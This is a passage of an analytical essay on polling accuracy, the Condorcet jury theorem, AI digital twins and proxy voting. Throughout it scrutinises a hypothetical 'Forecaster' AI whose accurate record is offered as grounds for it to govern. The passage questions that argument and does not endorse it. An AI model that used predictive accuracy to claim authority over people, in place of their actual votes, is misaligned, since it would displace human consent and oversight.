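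Gallup's triumph looks less impressive when judged by share of the vote, because his figure for Roosevelt was about seven points too low. Another pollster, Edward J. Wall, gave Roosevelt 52% in 1940 with a two-point margin of error, according to Time's *Polls on Trial*. Roosevelt won about 55%, so Wall named the winner but missed by more than his own margin. One reason to prefer forecasts that state a share and a margin is that they can fail in more ways than forecasts that only name a winner.

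Gallup wanted polls to do much more than predict elections. In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), he and Saul Rae presented the poll as a new instrument that could provide "a continuous chart" of what ordinary people thought. Gallup often quoted the British writer James Bryce, who had looked forward to a time when people could find out the majority's will at any moment (Igo 2006, *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*). Gallup and his rival Elmo Roper claimed that polls were more democratic than elections because they included people who did not vote.

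But elections tested only a small part of this claim. Lepore says that Gallup thought election forecasts served no great social purpose and made them only because he had no other way to prove that his surveys were accurate. When he reported what Americans thought about taxes or war, nobody could check his figure against a count. People may not even hold some of the opinions that such surveys record. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes a 1980 experiment in which researchers asked people whether to repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act". A third gave an opinion, although the act did not exist.

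Even a perfect election forecast predicts only the choices of people who get to vote. In the 1930s and 1940s, black Americans were about 10% of the population but less than 2% of Gallup's respondents. Lepore explains that Gallup knew the Southern states prevented them from voting. Including them in proportion to their share of the population might have made his forecasts worse. A sample that was reasonable for predicting the vote was therefore a bad guide to what the American people wanted.

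### Dewey, Truman and Lindsay Rogers

A week before the 1948 election, Gallup promised that the result would show everyone, "down to the last percentage point", how accurate his polls were. He predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman, but Truman won. Gallup had underestimated Truman's share by about five points, which was enough to make him pick the wrong winner in a close race. The 1936 forecast that made his name had a larger error but picked the right winner.

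Lenin had responded to a lost count by looking for reasons why it shouldn't decide anything, whereas the pollsters accepted that they had been wrong. AAPOR's *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research* (1949), the record of the profession's first full gathering after the election, refers openly to "the pollsters' miscalculations". Eight days after the vote, the Social Science Research Council had begun an investigation, which found, among other things, that pollsters had stopped interviewing too early and had misjudged how undecided voters would act. Lepore calls the report an ardent defence of sample surveys by social scientists who feared losing their own funding if surveys fell into disrepute. If she is right, even a testable claim can be judged by people with a stake in it when it fails, but in this case they could only explain the failure, because they couldn't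 report that Dewey had won.

This is good evidence for the defenders' position. An outside count exposed an error that Gallup had not seen, and pollsters had to explain it. But they could be held accountable partly because they had no power to stop the election or take office if their forecast was right.

Lindsay Rogers, a political scientist at Columbia University, published *The Pollsters* soon after the polls failed in 1948. He had drafted it before the election, and his main objection had little to do with accuracy. Rogers thought pollsters misunderstood representative government, which exists partly to protect minorities from majorities. He believed a legislator who voted according to the polls would be neglecting his constitutional duty, because finding out what most people think is not the same as governing by their consent. He also doubted that anyone could measure public opinion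 without manufacturing it. He wrote that Gallup was listening to democracy's "baby talk" rather than taking its pulse.

(His complaint had some awkward company. The Nation (2024) recalls that conservative opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal had called polls a threat to representative government, partly because Gallup's predictions favoured Roosevelt.)

A supporter of the Forecaster could fairly reply that it predicts a vote on a fixed question, so it doesn't have to decide what "public opinion" means, and that a real referendum can also let majorities mistreat minorities. But Rogers's main point still holds. If a constitution requires approval by a majority or two-thirds of the legislature, a survey of the country doesn't meet that requirement, however accurate it is.

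### Votes as evidence

Rogers believed that voting does more than reveal what people think. On a rival view, a vote is mainly a way to reveal something. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, attribute to Rousseau the ideas that there is a common good, that citizens sometimes misjudge it, and that an assembly whose members are honestly trying to identify it is the most reliable means of finding it. They connect these ideas to a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing correctly. Then the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine voters is right 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of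 the time.

This gives Anna, who lost the vote on the catch limit by fourteen to six, a reason to change her mind. If each of the twenty families is right 60% of the time, and the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, that split makes the majority's answer about 26 times as likely to be right as wrong.

But if votes are evidence, better evidence might replace them. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), an exchange about Grofman and Feld's article, Estlund describes Rousseau's goal as governing by the truth "despite the absence of any philosopher-king to reveal it". A defender of AI rule could reply that an AI can now reveal it.

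Grofman and Feld accept in the exchange that ordinary voters should sometimes defer. The best rule, they explain, gives each independent voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is now that voter's chance of being right. Take eight people who are each right 60% of the time and one who is right 90% of the time. The expert's vote should count for a little more than five ordinary votes. So the eight should defer unless at least seven of them disagree with her. (Grofman and Feld say six, but their formula gives seven.)

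Under the same formula, one very good judge counts for little against a large electorate. A judge who is right 97% of the time has a weight of 3.48, and a voter who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The judge should therefore count for between eight and nine voters, and a nine-vote majority on the other side would outweigh the judge. In a country of millions, the judge would hardly ever change the result.

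Real voters are not independent, and they may not be right 60% of the time. Waldron stresses that Condorcet's theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than a single voter when voters are usually wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time. Condorcet blamed prejudice for such results and feared that large assemblies would be prone to them, so he wanted unenlightened peoples to vote on fewer questions. The case for replacing voters with a better judge is therefore strongest when voters are wrong more often than right. Robespierre took a similar view of the people who would turn up to vote on the king.

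The Forecaster's 97% doesn't make it such a judge, though. Officials checked its predictions of how people would vote, not its judgment of how they *ought* to vote, and there is no agreed list of 200 right answers about the common good to score it against. If the Forecaster claimed that it should replace voters because it understood the common good better than they did, it would be making an untestable claim, which its record was supposed to help it avoid.

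The Forecaster's defenders might make a more modest argument. If votes are only evidence, then an exact forecast of them contains the same evidence, just as an exact prediction of a thermometer reading is as useful as the reading. Counting the votes would then add nothing. Within Grofman and Feld's model, this seems right for a perfect forecast, and nearly right for a very good one when the result isn't close.

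Rousseau may not have held the view this argument needs. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* argues that he thought the majority's opinion makes something the general will, and isn't merely strong evidence of it. On that reading, even a forecast of the vote that is certain to come true doesn't establish the general will, just as predicting that two people will marry doesn't make them married. This reading fits Rousseau's rule that even a legislator of superior intelligence cannot enact laws without the people's vote.

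Even someone who thinks votes are only evidence has to decide which votes the Forecaster should predict. Waldron argues that citizens can improve one another's judgment by debating before they vote, without losing their independence, as long as they don't simply copy each other. He finds it hard to see why Rousseau would have wanted an assembly rather than a door-to-door poll if discussion were unimportant. A forecast of how people would vote today may leave out what they would have learned from a debate. A forecast of how they would vote after a debate also has to predict the debate, and nobody can check it unless the debate and the vote take place.

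### Software that votes for citizens

In Asimov's *Franchise*, a computer's prediction replaces the vote completely. The computer interviews one man and nobody else takes part in the election, so there is no vote count to test the prediction against.

Predictions are easier to check in recent proposals for AI delegates, because each delegate predicts the choices of one person, who can be asked. How accurate these predictions are is an empirical question, but the proposals also differ in how much decisions would depend on them.

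César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies and collective decisions, proposed "augmented democracy" in 2018. Each citizen would have a *digital twin*, an AI model built from that person's data to predict their answers, so that citizens could take part in far more decisions than they have time for. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, describes a 2024 version by Gudiño and colleagues, who built simple twins from people's demographic characteristics and their choices between pairs of policies. The twins could potentially vote for their owners, but Gudiño and colleagues used them in a simulation. Predictions in the 2024 version can therefore inform a decision without making it, while in the full proposal a prediction could decide how a citizen votes, under that citizen's control.

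Lavi would let predictions decide more. Each citizen would have one AI delegate, which would process and vote on every legislative proposal. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their delegates and when to step in. Since the plan is meant to spare people from reading every bill, most votes would presumably be predictions that nobody had looked at. Lavi admits that the plan is speculative and almost paradoxical, because it needs powerful leaders to set up the system and then step aside.

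AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, makes an AI proxy's authority depend on how sure it is of a voter's position. The proxy need not consult her if her past behaviour clearly indicates a position, but it asks her when it is unsure. It can also guess her answer to a new question and check the guess with her, so that both learn how reliable it is. The excerpt treats proxies that actually cast votes as much more speculative than proxies that help people decide. It also raises the concern that people who leave politics to their proxies may lose the habit of forming their own views.

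Calibration matters a great deal for this design. Suppose Maya faces 200 ballot questions in a year and her proxy decides 150 of them without asking, with an average confidence of 95%. If the proxy is well calibrated, it will cast seven or eight votes that she would not have cast. If it is poorly calibrated, it may cast thirty, and she could not tell from its stated confidence. She can check its calibration by answering a random selection of the questions herself before she sees its guesses.

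Maya can check her delegate's claims against her own answers only if the delegate is trying to predict those answers. Lavi compares delegates to lawyers, who use their expertise to represent a client's interests as well as her preferences, and says delegates would not be political clones. Suppose Maya's delegate works out that she would benefit from a pension reform and supports it, although she would reject it. The delegate is then relying on a form of hypothetical consent rather than predicted assent, so asking Maya will show that she disagrees but not that the delegate was wrong about her interests.

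Delegates can also make the same mistakes. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters judge independently. Grofman and Feld calculate that nine voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority decision 73% of the time, but only 68% if five of them form a bloc that votes as its own majority decides. Millions of citizens with separate delegates might still depend on one company's model. A 52–48 majority survives if that model gets a random 3% of its users wrong, but the proposal loses 49–51 if the model turns 3% of the electorate from Yes to No. Officials could catch an error of that size by asking several thousand randomly chosen citizens how they would have voted, before telling them how their delegates did vote.

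## How well AI systems now predict opinions and votes

The Forecaster predicts what share of a country will vote Yes, regardless of which people do. Maya's voting delegate predicts what Maya herself will say. An AI system can predict the share well even if it predicts individuals badly, because its errors about them can cancel out in the total.

Suppose 1,000 people vote in a referendum and 580 vote Yes. One model predicts No for 100 of the Yes voters and Yes for 100 of the No voters. It is wrong about a fifth of the people, but its total of 580 Yes votes is exactly right. A second model is wrong about only 90 people, all of them Yes voters it predicted would vote No. It is much more accurate about individuals, but it predicts 490 Yes votes and therefore the wrong winner.

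A model can get the total right with no information about individual voters. If 58% of people vote Yes and the model labels a random 58% of them as Yes voters, its total will be right, and so will about 51% of its labels. Labeling everyone a Yes voter would raise the share of correct labels to 58%, but the model would then predict a unanimous result.

### A poll of digital twins

In a *synthetic poll*, an AI model answers in place of human respondents. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) compares synthetic polls with three surveys that Americans took between January and April of that year.

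Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains how the synthetic polls worked. Each digital twin stood for one person who had taken the real survey. Its profile listed demographic facts, such as age, income, religious attendance and 2024 vote, along with 71 answers the person had given to an earlier survey of political attitudes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 added an "expert reflection", a few inferences that a social scientist might draw from the profile. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the survey as that person, one question at a time, with its previous answers included in the prompt. There were 6,700 twins for the January survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April. Because each twin was based on someone who took the real survey, differences in who was polled can hardly explain any differences between the real and synthetic results.

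They differed a good deal anyway. Across nearly 300 questions, Pew Research Center found an average gap of 12 percentage points between the synthetic and human figures, and on about 28% of questions the gap was more than 15 points. Pew Research Center also broke the gap down by group. It was 16.1 points for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, counting people who lean towards a party as its supporters. By race, it was 15.1 points for Black adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults, 13.5 for Asian adults and 12.5 for white adults. (Small groups usually produce larger gaps, because fewer individual errors can cancel, so these differences needn't all come from the model's picture of each group. But that can't explain the result for Republicans, who are a large group.)

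The twins also overestimated presidential approval, a standard polling question. In January 2026, 37% of Americans approved of Donald Trump's job performance, but the synthetic figure was 46%. By April real approval had fallen to 34%, while the synthetic figure was still 46%. Pew Research Center had last measured approval that high in February 2025. The twins were close for Democrats, but 88% of Republican twins approved of Trump both times, compared with 72% and then 69% of real Republicans. Repeating the previous human poll would have given an error of three points each time.

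Some of the other misses involved recent events that the model's training data may not have covered. For example, only 17% of twins thought it acceptable for immigration officers to wear face coverings, against 38% of real people. But the average gap was also 12 points on more than 120 questions that had appeared in earlier surveys.

The twins were also too well informed. When asked which of several rights the First Amendment guarantees, 98% of them chose correctly, compared with 52% of Americans. This is a problem for using synthetic polls to forecast consent, because the answers of respondents who know more than the public are closer to hypothetical consent than to predicted assent.

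### Missing answers and disagreeing models

The twins disagreed with one another less than real people do. Pew Research Center found that 47% of the synthetic poll's questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, whereas every answer in the human surveys was chosen by at least one person. On trade between the United States and China, 98% of the twins answered that China benefits more, compared with 42% of Americans.

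Part of the explanation may be that the model gives each twin the most likely answer for its group, much as a forecaster might call everyone a Yes voter. About 58% of Republicans have a favourable view of Israel. Giving every Republican twin the most likely Republican answer would make nearly all of them favourable, and 95% of them were. Each answer is a sensible guess about one person, but together the answers misstate the group's opinion. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Pew Research Center reports that 97% of Hispanic twins were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with only 42% of Hispanic adults. More Hispanic adults said they were unlikely to follow it than likely, so the model was wrong about which answer was more common.

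The results depend on which model makes the predictions. Pew Research Center repeated the January survey with GPT-5.1 answering for the same 6,700 people. Its average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the two models made different mistakes. GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale, while Opus tended to choose the middle. GPT-5.1 predicted that everyone was dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Opus predicted that 70% were, and 69% of the real respondents were. But GPT-5.1 was nearly exact on whether there are clear solutions to most of the country's big problems, while Opus was about 30 points too low.

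In the human survey, 60% of Americans said that abortion should be legal in all or most cases. The share was 62% among the Opus twins and 48% among the GPT-5.1 twins. If a government had used twins instead of a referendum to settle the question, the outcome would have depended on which company's model it chose.

The 12-point gap may not show how accurately AI can predict opinion. Pew Research Center compared the twins with human polls, which have errors of their own, rather than with a count of votes. Previous research has found that models are generally more accurate when researchers ask them directly for a population's overall figures, but Pew chose twins because they show which people and questions a model gets wrong. Opus also ran on a low reasoning setting, and newer models or better methods might be much more accurate.

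### How accurate human polls are

To judge the twins fairly, we need to know how accurate ordinary polls are. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) compared the polls with the results in 27 races for governor and the Senate. The polls correctly pointed to large Democratic gains, but they understated the Democrats' margin by about 4 points on average. In both the Senate and governor's races in Texas and Georgia, they understated it by 8 to 9 points.

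These polling errors are errors in the margin, the difference between two candidates' shares, so they need to be roughly halved for comparison with the synthetic ones. If a poll has a race at 52–48 and the result is 54–46, it has missed the margin by four points but each candidate's share by two. Human polls therefore missed shares of the vote by about 2 points, while the twins missed shares of opinion by 12. The comparison is rough, because choosing between two well-known candidates is simpler than answering many of the survey questions.

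The invented Forecaster's predictions of the Yes share miss by 2 points on average. Human pollsters had about the same average error in a year when they did worse than in the previous two midterms. If AI systems reached that standard, they would predict votes about as well as pollsters already do by asking voters.

The polls understated the Democrat's margin in 26 of the 27 races, so averaging more of them would not have removed the error. Pew thinks it is too early to say why. The veteran pollster Matt Towery told a Tampa television station that pollsters may have overcorrected after missing Republican voters in earlier elections.

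### One very good call in Florida

FOX 13's AI-assisted model predicted the 2026 Florida governor's race more accurately than the final polls did. According to the station's *Polling after the 2026 midterms*, those polls had the Republican Byron Donalds ahead by an average of four to five points. The model's most likely scenario had him winning by 1.1 points, and he won by 1.3.

This is less impressive than it sounds. The model used polls and the station's own calculations about turnout and independent voters, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed. The prediction the station's political editor made on Election Day was also less precise than a 1.1-point margin. He expected something like "47-point something percent to 48-point something percent", which fits any margin from almost nothing to almost two points.

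Luck could also produce a call this close. Suppose a model's errors on the margin follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two-thirds of its forecasts land within 5 points of the result. About 3% of its forecasts will land within 0.2 points. If 50 newsrooms each ran a model like that independently, at least one would have about an 80% chance of coming that close, and that newsroom would have the most reason to run a story about it. FOX 13 itself warns that one election doesn't establish a track record.

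### A model's own vote and a forecast of everyone's

A longer record, from Switzerland, at first looks much like the Forecaster's. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine models the official information on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. When given a short German summary of each proposal, GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 (97.9%) and Grok 4.20 in 60.4%. The other models fell in between, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Barmettler left out because it refused to answer so often.

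But Barmettler had asked the models how they would vote, not how the Swiss would. Grok voted No on 45 of the 48 proposals, so its score is roughly what a person would get by voting No every time. That score is no evidence of how well Grok could forecast a referendum, because Grok might have correctly predicted that many of the proposals it rejected would pass.

GPT-5.4's score is also hard to interpret because news reports of the results were probably in its training data. Barmettler calls this the most serious problem with comparing the models' votes to the outcomes, and tested for it by comparing votes held before and after a model's release. Cohere's Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop was statistically significant, which is some evidence that the models weren't relying only on memory. But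 these figures don't cover GPT-5.4, and each model had only eight later votes, so one vote changed its later score by 12.5 percentage points.

The same problem affects a more direct attempt to simulate an election. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) gave OpenAI's models the social and demographic profiles of Czech survey panel members and had the models choose a party for each person. GPT-4o's results for the 2021 parliamentary election were about as accurate as the late polls. But the election had taken place years earlier, so GPT-4o may have reproduced a result from its training data and might not be able to predict the next election.

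Forecasts published before a vote avoid this problem. Examples for referendums are hard to find, but there is one for the 2026 midterms. In October, Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here's What They Said* described an experiment in which Claude and ChatGPT wrote thousands of short television scenes, each with a news anchor announcing who had won a race. If the Democrat won in six of eight scenes, the blog counted that as a 75% chance of winning. It used fiction because an earlier study had found that ChatGPT predicted better when it told a story set in the future. For "blind" scenes, the models received only the candidates' names, the race and the date. For others, they also received polls and fundraising figures.

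Over the first two days, the blind scenes mostly had Republicans winning the Senate races in Texas, Ohio and Kansas, as they usually do. Democrats won all three, according to The Blaze's *As polls faltered, prediction markets knew a blue wave was coming* (2026). Kansas was hard to call, since traders on the prediction market Polymarket also favoured the Republican until a few days before the election. Ohio was easier because eight of the last ten polls there favoured the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, as reported in WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026).

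Giving the models the polls changed their predictions. In Texas, all 24 usable scenes had the Democrat, James Talarico, winning, although the blog's forecast gave him only a 65% chance. He won, but one race can't show whether the models' certainty was justified, and they may have mostly repeated who was ahead in the polls. If so, their predictions still depended on pollsters asking people how they would vote.

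### Predicting one named person

Polls don't help the delegate much, because they don't show what Maya thinks. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can predict a person's responses from detailed information about them. To create a "digital twin" of each participant, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic choices and other subjects. They then compared 1,784 of the same people with their twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies.

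Their main measure of accuracy is

1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) ÷ (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 for someone who answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A perfect twin would score 1. The researchers compared the full twins with three cruder methods:

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
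|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person, while random answers score 0.629. The person's answers added very little, and the difference between 0.746 and 0.748 was not statistically significant.

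A model can score high on this measure without any information about the individual. Suppose half of a group answers 3 on the seven-point scale and the other half answers 5. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is always one point off, so it scores 0.83 without distinguishing between any two people.

Correlation shows this more clearly. It measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The full twins averaged 0.20, so their answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people (the square of 0.2). Peng and colleagues compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' correlation was even lower for political questions.

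The personal data helped a little in telling people apart. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might both answer 3. Twins with the full data might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order. A delegate that casts votes needs more than the right order, because it could correctly predict that Maya likes a pension reform more than Tom does and still get her vote wrong.

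The errors also did not cancel when the researchers averaged over everyone. The twins' average answers were about as accurate as the averages from a random sample of ten people. Many of the errors were in the same direction, as with the second model in the referendum example. For example, the twins' answers expressed more trust than those of the people they modeled, and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare.

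Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down, which raised the correlation to 0.23. This suggests a more capable model isn't automatically a better twin. Later systems could still succeed, particularly if developers train them for this task or give them better data.

Two earlier studies had reported much higher figures. In one, researchers built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Relative accuracy allows for the fact that people don't always give the same answer twice. If people match their own earlier answers 80% of the time and their twins match them 68% of the time, relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is reasonable, since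 people's changes of mind shouldn't count against the twins, but it doesn't show how much of the score a model could have reached from demographics alone. Peng and colleagues add that both earlier studies used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral people's social media posts and asked each model to fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The predictions weren't consistently better with the posts than without them, and adding more posts didn't reliably help. The models did best with people whose scores were near the middle of the range, where a middling guess is nearly right anyway. These models are fairly old and the test measured personality, so this is only indirect evidence about votes.

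### Brazilian voters and 67 proposals

The experiment closest to Maya's delegate used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. As *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes it, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half, giving the models only those volunteers' demographic information and political leanings.

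The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, predicted about 77% of the choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted 70%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The models also usually did better than a simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule doesn't apply, the models were still right between 65% and 77% of the time.

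That result is much better than a correlation of 0.2 would suggest, but the two figures measure different things. Some proposals are popular with nearly everyone, and a model that had learned which ones could do better than chance without learning much about any particular voter. The models were also more accurate for left-wing volunteers than for centrists and conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without. If delegates like these cast real votes, they would vote against some groups' wishes more often than others'. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and all but GPT-3.5 Turbo were small, so current ones might do better on the same test.

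The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers calculated how often each proposal won its pairings and checked how closely a small sample's results matched those of all 267 volunteers, with 100% being a perfect match. A random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, scored around 30%. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to around 75%. A 25% sample was already much more accurate, and the models added only 7 to 10 points.

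## Whether a good record supports a forecast about the AI's own authority

Pew's digital twins missed public opinion by 12 points on average, but suppose a later system matches the Forecaster's record, predicting the winner in 194 of 200 referendums with an average miss of 2 points. Someone could accept that record and still doubt the next forecast, that 58% would vote to let the Forecaster govern. They might ask how many of the 200 votes were hard to predict, and how many resembled a vote on rule by an AI.

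### Easy votes and close ones

Suppose 170 of the 200 referendums were lopsided, with one side far ahead in every poll, and the Forecaster called all of them correctly. The other 30 were close, and it called 24 of those correctly. Its overall record is 97%, but it was right on only 80% of the close votes, which were the hard ones to forecast. Someone who followed the polls in the lopsided votes and tossed a coin for the others would expect to get 185 right, or 92.5%. The 80% is also imprecise because it is based on only 30 votes, and the Forecaster's true success rate on close votes could easily be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

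Ordinary polls have done about as well in close votes. Fisher and Renwick (2016), in *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums*, compared final polls with results in national referendums since 1990, in democracies other than Switzerland. In 20 of these votes, the polls put support for change between 45% and 55%. By the paper's figures, the side that was ahead won 16 of them, which is also 80%. A forecast of 58% looks safer, since change won all six votes in which the polls put support for it between 55% and 60%.

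But these counts seem to leave out the worst failures. Fisher and Renwick had final polls for 99 referendums, and in 19 of them the polls were off by more than ten points, sometimes by more than 20 or even 40. They set these 19 aside before looking at the close votes. Some of the 19 had attracted little attention and some of the polls were poor, but often the reason for the error was unclear.

The Forecaster's average error can hide failures of this kind. If its errors follow a bell curve and average 2 points in size, it will overstate the Yes vote by 8 points or more about once in 1,400 forecasts. The risk is much greater if unusual votes sometimes produce errors like those 19, and an average taken mostly over ordinary votes wouldn't reveal it.

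### Votes unlike earlier ones

Suppose only five of the 200 referendums resembled a vote on AI rule, perhaps because each would have given real power to an institution that had never held any. The Forecaster called all five correctly. If its true miss rate on such votes were 45%, it would still have a 0.55⁵ chance of calling five in a row, which is about 5%. A higher miss rate would make the perfect run less likely than that. Statisticians therefore call 45% the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. For n correct calls and no misses, the bound is

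1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A forecaster that calls five out of five votes correctly may still be only slightly better than a coin toss, because its true error rate could be as high as about 45% at 95% confidence. With 100 similar votes, all called correctly, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

(The bound is close to the worst case, not the likeliest one. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of a miss as one more than the number of past misses, divided by two more than the number of past forecasts. After five correct calls that gives 1/7, or about 14%.)

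Both calculations assume that the next vote is like the earlier ones, as if all were balls drawn from the same bag. The arithmetic can't test this assumption. Somebody has to decide which past votes are similar enough to count, and no country seems to have voted on whether an AI should govern it. Votes in which a ruler asked for approval of his own power might qualify. Pinochet held three in Chile. Official results gave him 79% in 1978 and 69% for his new constitution in 1980, both without electoral rolls, but in 1988 only 44% voted to keep him in office. A forecaster who counted all three as similar to a vote on AI rule would have very mixed precedents.

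Fisher and Renwick's figures show how much a forecast can depend on which past results it starts from. The day before Britain voted on leaving the European Union, they reported that the option for change had won most of the votes in 69% of the 268 referendums they examined. Only 40% of the proposals passed, because many countries also require a minimum turnout or level of support. In 21 cases the prime minister opposed the change, as David Cameron did in Britain, and only one of those proposals passed. Somebody estimating the chance of a vote to leave could have started from 69%, 40% or 5%. Fisher and Renwick thought the 5% figure looked bad for Leave, but Leave won.

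The Forecaster's defenders can improve their case by treating novel votes as a separate category. Many referendums were the first of their kind. If the Forecaster had called 30 such votes in advance without a miss, the upper bound on its error rate for them would be just under 10%, and those 30 would be better evidence than the 170 easy votes. Relying on them would still mean assuming that AI rule is no harder to forecast than earlier novelties, but the Forecaster would at least have predicted novel votes correctly before.

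### Four unusual referendums

Human pollsters have a long record on ordinary elections. The University of Southampton (2018) reported that pre-election polls missed by 2.1 points on average in the 1940s and 1950s and by about 2 points since 2000. Between 2016 and 2023 pollsters also forecast votes on four unusual constitutional questions: whether Britain should leave the EU, whether Colombia should accept a peace deal with the FARC guerrillas, whether Chile should adopt a new constitution, and whether Australia should create an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. The figures below leave out undecided voters.

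| Referendum | Option | Average of final polls | Result | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 | Remain in the EU | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| Colombia, 2016 | Accept the peace deal | 64% | 50% (narrowly lost) | 14 |
| Chile, 2022 | Approve the constitution | 44% | 38% | 6 |
| Australia, 2023 | Create the Voice | 42% | 40% | 2 |

The British Polling Council listed seven final polls by its members for the 2016 EU referendum. All seven overstated support for Remain, and only one had Leave ahead. Pollsters usually adjust their samples using the results of previous elections, but as Good Authority explained before the vote, the last referendum on British membership had been in 1975. On the eve of the vote, *Final combined EU Referendum forecast* (Fisher and Shorrocks, 2016) combined several kinds of forecast, including polls and betting markets, and gave Remain a 66.5% chance of winning.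 One result can't show that 66.5% was wrong, since events with a one-in-three chance happen fairly often. But in 2019 Fisher, Kenny and Shorrocks admitted that combining forecasts, despite its good track record, had not worked for the referendum or the 2017 general election.

The British Polling Council called the referendum a "unique event" whose lessons might not apply to general elections. That is reasonable, but by the same reasoning, success in predicting ordinary votes is only weak evidence that a forecast of a unique one will be right.

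The polls did much worse in Colombia. The government announced the wording of the question at the end of August, and all eight polls taken between then and the vote had Yes ahead by at least 17 points. No won by fewer than 56,000 votes out of almost 13 million. Panoramas' *Why Colombia Rejected Peace, and How It Will Move Forward* (2016) quotes the foreign minister's admission that "There was no Plan B." The statistician Andrew Gelman's *Did Colombia really vote no in that peace referendum* (2016) quotes an argument that officials could have misclassified as many as 400,000 votes, far more than the margin of victory. If so, nobody can be sure which side won. But misclassification on that scale can't account for the polls' error, because the last two overstated the Yes share by 12 and 16 points.

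By August 2022, every poll in Chile correctly pointed to rejection of the draft constitution, although 78% of voters had wanted a new constitution in 2020 and one poll in late January 2022 had 63% approving the draft. Judged only by the winner, the pollsters made no errors, but the five polls in the table, which finished about two weeks before the vote, overstated support for the draft by between 3 and 10 points. Voting was compulsory in 2022 and turnout was 86%, up from 51% in 2020, so a large part of the electorate had not taken part in the earlier vote.

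Polls predicted Australia's Voice referendum well, and the election analyst Kevin Bonham called it a triumph for polling. His *Voice Referendum Polling Accuracy* (2023) reports that the final polls overstated Yes by only 1.9 points on average, and that Newspoll, the most accurate, had the result at 40–60 and turnout within a point. Two firms, Morgan and Essential, missed by 6 or 7 points, which Bonham thinks happened because they interviewed too many people who follow politics closely. State figures were also less reliable. The polling firm Resolve had Yes winning Tasmania 56–44, but No won there by almost 18 points, according to The Conversation's *Albanese and Labor slump to worst position in Newspoll since 2022 election*.

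An error the size of the British, Chilean or Australian one would not have reversed a forecast majority of 58%, but an error the size of the Colombian one would have. This is decent support for the Forecaster's defenders, but it justifies a good deal less certainty than a 1 in 1,400 chance of being wrong.

In all four countries the polls overstated support for the government's side. This doesn't always happen. In Greece in 2015 the government urged voters to reject the terms of a bailout, and far more of them did so than the polls had suggested. Still, in some cases the pattern may arise because people give pollsters the answers they consider socially acceptable. In 2009 the Swiss firm gfs.bern forecast that 53% of voters would oppose a ban on new minarets, which the government also opposed, but 57.5% voted for it. Swissinfo's *SBC to use polls again after minaret debacle* reports that, according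 to an outside study at Zurich University, people had probably given pollsters socially acceptable answers. People might be at least as reluctant to tell a powerful AI that they don't want it to govern. Whether that would make the Forecaster's prediction less accurate depends on where it gets its information.

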